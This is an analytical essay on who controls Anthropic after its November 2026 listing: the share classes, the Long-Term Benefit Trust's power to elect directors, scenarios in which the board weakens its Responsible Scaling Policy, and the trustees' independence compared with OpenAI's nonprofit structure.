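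Outsiders cannot easily check the basis for the determination. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. The redactions included forecasts for future models, which are central to the determination because it depends on expectations.

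There is no public account of how the board or the Trust responded to the determination, or whether either discussed it beforehand. The RSP did not require a vote. The directors had some formal responsibility for the disclosure, because US securities law requires a majority of a company's directors to sign its registration statement and can make them liable for serious misstatements in it. The trustees have no such role. The policy's only specific assurance that they would hear of the change promptly was their right to regular briefings.

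On November 30, Anthropic announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The chief executive's essay announcing the pause, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), presented Anthropic's recent actions as voluntary first steps that the company hoped to formalize over time. Under the RSP, the executives can pause and resume releases without asking the board or the Trust, unless the decision to resume relies heavily on marginal risk. A pause in general release does not in itself stop Anthropic from using new models internally, where they speed up its research.

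## How much independent power does the Trust hold?

The board can take away the Trust's rights over Risk Reports and reviewers by amending the RSP, so the Trust's more durable power is its right to elect four of Anthropic's seven directors. The terms of the November 2026 listing protect that right well against outside investors but less well against the founders, because the Trust cannot always fill one of its four seats on its own.

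### The listing terms

Anthropic now has five classes of common stock and, as Lichtenberg reports, offered only one of them, Class A, in the listing.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | General matters, 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F | The co-founders' company | General matters, 50.1% | No |
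| T | The Trust | Electing and removing Class T directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The general vote elects three directors, and the founders' single Class F share can decide all three elections. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the final prospectus put Amazon's stake at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4%, but that both companies hold Class N stock and cannot vote for directors. Some suppliers have contractual rights over when Anthropic can draw financing, though Zinner notes that this does not show that any supplier has used those rights to pressure the company.

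Chief executive Dario Amodei also controls some votes beyond the founders' share. Two irrevocable proxies among the S-1's exhibits let him vote the shares of charitable stockholders, according to Rijo (2026), *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

The Trust elects the other four directors, but the board's Nominating and Governance Committee can reject its choice for one designated seat, or its decision to remove the director who holds that seat. The dispute can then go to an employee vote. Rijo notes that employees lose their voting stock if they join a competitor.

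Daniela Amodei sits on this committee. Nasdaq normally expects a nominating committee to consist of independent directors, but exempts a "controlled company". KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story, explains that Anthropic qualifies for the exemption because the Trust controls most of the board seats. The Trust's power therefore allows Amodei, a founder, to help review one of the Trust's choices.

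The Trust needs the designated seat for a majority. The founders can fill three seats and the Trust can fill three without anyone's approval. If the two groups of directors disagree, the seventh director, who holds the designated seat, decides.

### If the board weakens the RSP against the Trust's advice

Suppose the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose removing the Trust's power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports, and the trustees object. The board must consult the trustees before approving the change. They can ask for the reasons and try to persuade the directors, but they cannot tell the directors they elected how to vote. They may have little time, since the RSP sets no minimum period for consultation.

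If all seven seats are filled, the Trust's four directors can defeat the proposal by four votes to three, but it passes by the same margin if one of them supports it. If one of the Trust's seats is vacant and the remaining directors split by who elected them, the vote is tied. Before the listing, the charter let the chief executive break a tie, so Dario Amodei could have proposed a change and cast the deciding vote for it. Without such a rule, a tied proposal ordinarily fails.

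The trustees could also remove a director who supports the proposal. If they acted before the vote, removal alone might be enough to block the proposal, because it would turn the trustees' 4–3 defeat into a 3–3 tie. Under the old tie-breaking rule, they would still have lost. If the director held the designated seat, the committee could reject the removal, and the trustees might then have to win an employee vote.

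The trustees would first have to agree among themselves. One of the five trustee positions was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. If the trustees decide on directors by majority, as they do when they appoint new trustees, three of the remaining four would have to support removing the director. They would then need to find a replacement willing to join the board during a public fight.

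Replacing directors becomes harder if several of them disagree with the Trust. If all four supported the proposal, the trustees could replace three without anyone's approval, but they would still lose by one vote unless they had the designated seat as well.

Suppose the board approves the change and the trustees later choose enough new directors to form a majority that opposes it. The new majority could restore the old policy, but the RSP's procedure starts with a proposal from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who wanted the change. The board could instruct the chief executive to make the proposal or, in an extreme case, appoint a new one. Until the old policy was restored, the weaker one would apply, and Anthropic could release models under it. The Trust has no power to suspend an amendment while it looks for new directors.

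Staff could also resist. OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. According to Fortune (2026), nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board reversed its decision. Most of the directors who had removed Altman then left. Stokel-Walker (2026) notes in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that an independent review attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust rather than to concerns about AI safety. Whatever its reason, the board had the legal right to fire Altman but could not make the decision last. Anthropic's trustees would run a similar risk if they replaced directors to overrule a popular chief executive.

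### Who can change the Trust itself?

According to Anthropic's 2023 account, supermajorities of stockholders could act without the trustees' consent. AI Lab Watch's post *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could therefore apparently overrule or even abolish the Trust. It added that Anthropic had not publicly shown that the trustees could do anything the stockholders disliked.

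This criticism was strong while the terms were secret, because a few large investors might have been able to reach a low threshold together. The threshold now appears to have been high. According to an automated entry in Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, one route to an amendment from November 2025 requires 85% of the voting power. The Trust had gained the right to elect a majority of the board a year earlier.

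The charter in force just before the listing looks more protective. loops found that converting the Trust's Class T stock into ordinary stock required the Trust's consent and supermajorities of several other classes, and found nothing in the charter that let stockholders override the Trust.

This is consistent with the 2023 account, because the charter protects the stock while the trust agreement governs the people who hold it. If stockholders could rewrite the trust agreement, they might change how the Trust selects trustees, and the new trustees could then consent to the conversion. The consent requirement is therefore only as strong as the trust agreement. loops presumed that the agreement let some large majority of stockholders dissolve the Trust.

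The trust agreement is now public. On October 22, 2026, a Wall Street Journal article, published in German by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), described the Trust as opaque and its rules as undisclosed. Four days later, Anthropic filed its S-1 with the agreement as Exhibit 99.1, according to Rijo's account of the exhibits. Stokel-Walker reports that changing the structure would require substantial agreement from various parties.

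The listing also changed who could win a stockholder vote. If a threshold counts votes on general matters, outside investors cannot reach a simple majority without the founders. The founders could not reach a supermajority alone either. At 85%, for example, they would need about 70% of the votes they do not hold. Outside investors acting alone are therefore a much smaller threat to the Trust than investors and founders acting together.

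Under the 2023 design, only the company and certain large, long-standing stockholders can enforce the trust agreement. Those stockholders might be able to sue trustees they thought had put safety too far ahead of profit, but the people most exposed to harm could not sue trustees for neglecting safety.

loops also raised the possibility that a separate voting agreement, which was not public, restricted the Trust's choice of directors. Rijo's list of exhibits includes a stockholders' agreement but no voting agreement. Companies commonly end such agreements when they list, so any restriction may have lapsed.

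### Notice of major decisions

The Bilanz article says that the Trust can block important decisions. The charter that loops examined gave the Trust a weaker power, the right to advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else or transferring a majority of Anthropic's shares. loops presumed that this was meant to give the Trust time to act through its directors. The trustees can block some decisions directly, such as the choice of an outside reviewer, but those powers come from the RSP.

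The examples in loops do not include changing the RSP. The trustees would normally learn of a proposed change because the RSP requires the board to consult them. The board could remove that requirement, but it would have to consult them one last time to do so.

Anthropic has also planned for someone not bound by its mission obtaining the Class T stock. According to the KSL story, directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions. But those provisions would be a weak substitute for the Trust, which Anthropic created because it thought they gave directors too little reason to serve the public.

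### Can the founders and employees overrule the Trust?

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely through the Class F share, and that together with the employees they can overrule the Trust.

This is right about the designated seat, and control of the board can depend on that seat. If the committee rejects the Trust's candidate and the employees agree, the Trust has only three directors it chose freely. If they block the removal of a director who sides with the founders, the founders' side can win by four votes to three.

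That description is less accurate for the Trust's powers in general. Rejecting a candidate does not let the founders fill the seat with their own choice, and the Trust can still choose the other three directors without them. The trustees also keep their approval rights under the RSP until the board changes the policy.

The employees may not side with the founders, either. Although executives can promote or fire them, and employees with shares would gain if the company grew faster, they also see how Anthropic trains and tests its models. They might support a trustee's warning that the executives had rejected. The employee vote could then help the Trust overcome a committee that includes one of the founders.

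Anthropic defends this arrangement in its S-1 by saying that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". If they care more about safety than future trustees do, their influence over the seventh seat guards against a poor choice by the Trust. Popular AI says the structure could shield long-term research from investors who want faster returns, but concentrates power in a small group. The Trust was supposed to be a check on that group as well as on investors.

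Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. At that point the Class F share will disappear and directors will serve staggered three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election at a time. The Trust would then be much more independent of management than it is now. But Anthropic said in November 2026 that it had already met the threshold for automated AI research, so some of the most important decisions may be made while the founders are still there.

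### Are the trustees independent and qualified?

Critics have also questioned how the trustees use their powers. The Trust was slow to fill its seats on the board, and its appointees were not a majority when the board approved versions 2.2 and 3.0 of the RSP, two of the most disputed changes to the policy. One of the Trust's seats was vacant again in October 2026.

The Trust has reason to choose directors carefully, since a bad appointment could do more damage than a short vacancy. A director of a large AI company needs relevant experience and few conflicts of interest, and loops presumed that Jay Kreps resigned because of such a conflict. The need for care explains some delay, but the Trust took fifteen months to fill its third seat, a long time to leave its main power partly unused. An earlier appointment might not have changed either vote on the RSP, since the directors the Trust did elect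 may have supported the changes.

Mowshowitz has a different complaint, that the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The four trustees serving in October 2026 came from global health, national security, economics and astrophysics. None was known primarily for AI safety research, unlike the former trustee Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in September 2026.

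Anthropic defends the broader selection. When it announced Ben Bernanke's appointment, it said the trustees were chosen for their expertise across many areas, held no equity, and were independent of management and investors. Daniela Amodei argued that Bernanke's experience at the Federal Reserve would help the company anticipate AI's effects on workers and economies.

This is a good defense of the Trust's original role. Choosing directors requires judgment about people more than technical knowledge, and trustees can ask for outside help. The defense is less convincing for the tasks the RSP has since added. Trustees now approve the experts who review Anthropic's risk assessments, and may have to decide whether a marginal risk argument justifies going ahead. A trustee who can find the weak point in a technical argument without help would be useful for both tasks.

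Anthropic also has some say in who the trustees are. Its board chose the first five, and when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined in January 2026, Anthropic said the trustees select new members in consultation with the company. According to Zinner, a majority of the existing trustees now appoints each new one after notifying the Nominating and Governance Committee, which can comment on the choice but cannot veto it. Trustees serve one-year terms that the other trustees can renew without limit, so management cannot refuse to renew a trustee it disagrees with.

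Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people in this way was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the company's mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. Those doubts should fade as the Trust replaces its members. Only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, remained of the original five in October 2026. But trustees choose their successors, so the founders' choices may still shape the Trust indirectly.

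Cuéllar left the Trust in August 2026, seven months after joining it, to become an Anthropic executive. A trustee who hopes to work for the company has a reason to avoid upsetting its leaders, and a ban on owning shares while serving does not remove that reason. Cuéllar did give up his position as trustee when he changed roles, and there is no evidence that the prospect of a job affected his decisions. His knowledge of the Trust's concerns may even be useful inside the company. A waiting period between the two jobs would address the problem without implying that he did anything wrong.

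### Too weak or too hard to remove?

Some legal scholars worry that the guardians of a company's mission may have too much power. Harvard law professor Jesse Fried discussed Ben & Jerry's with Fortune. The ice cream maker's independent board kept authority over its social mission after Unilever bought the company. Fried called this "an ill-considered arrangement" because the board could damage Unilever and Unilever could not easily remove its members. Fortune reports that several US states sold Unilever holdings worth almost $1 billion in total.

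Fried's objection is the opposite of AI Lab Watch's. Investors who can easily remove the trustees can also stop them from protecting the public, but if nobody can remove the trustees, nobody can correct their mistakes. Anthropic's compromise is to have trustees hold each other to account every year and to make the Trust difficult but possible to change. Whether this is too weak depends on whether a determined company or a misguided trustee is the greater danger. For catastrophic risks, the company seems the greater danger, because a mistaken release could do irreversible harm, while the usual result of a mistaken delay is lost money and time.

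OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, its equivalent of the Trust, has stronger formal powers. It can appoint and remove every director of the company, and one of its committees can halt the release of a model even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. OpenAI agreed to these terms with California's attorney general, so it cannot drop them as easily as Anthropic's board can amend the RSP. But the foundation owns 26% of the company, and many of its directors also sit on the company's board. Anthropic's trustees are more separate from the business they oversee but have less power to stop it. Frazier found no explicit rule in Anthropic's filing that executives must defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model.

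Outsiders have few ways to judge how the trustees use the powers they do have. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar who studies nonprofits, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well companies are governed because they do not have to disclose very much. The trustees have one public outlet in Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), in which the company assesses its own progress in five areas, including technical AI safety. The report ends with two pages of commentary from the Trust, and Anthropic plans to publish one like it every year. If the board weakened the RSP against their advice, the trustees could say so in the commentary, though perhaps not until months after the change.
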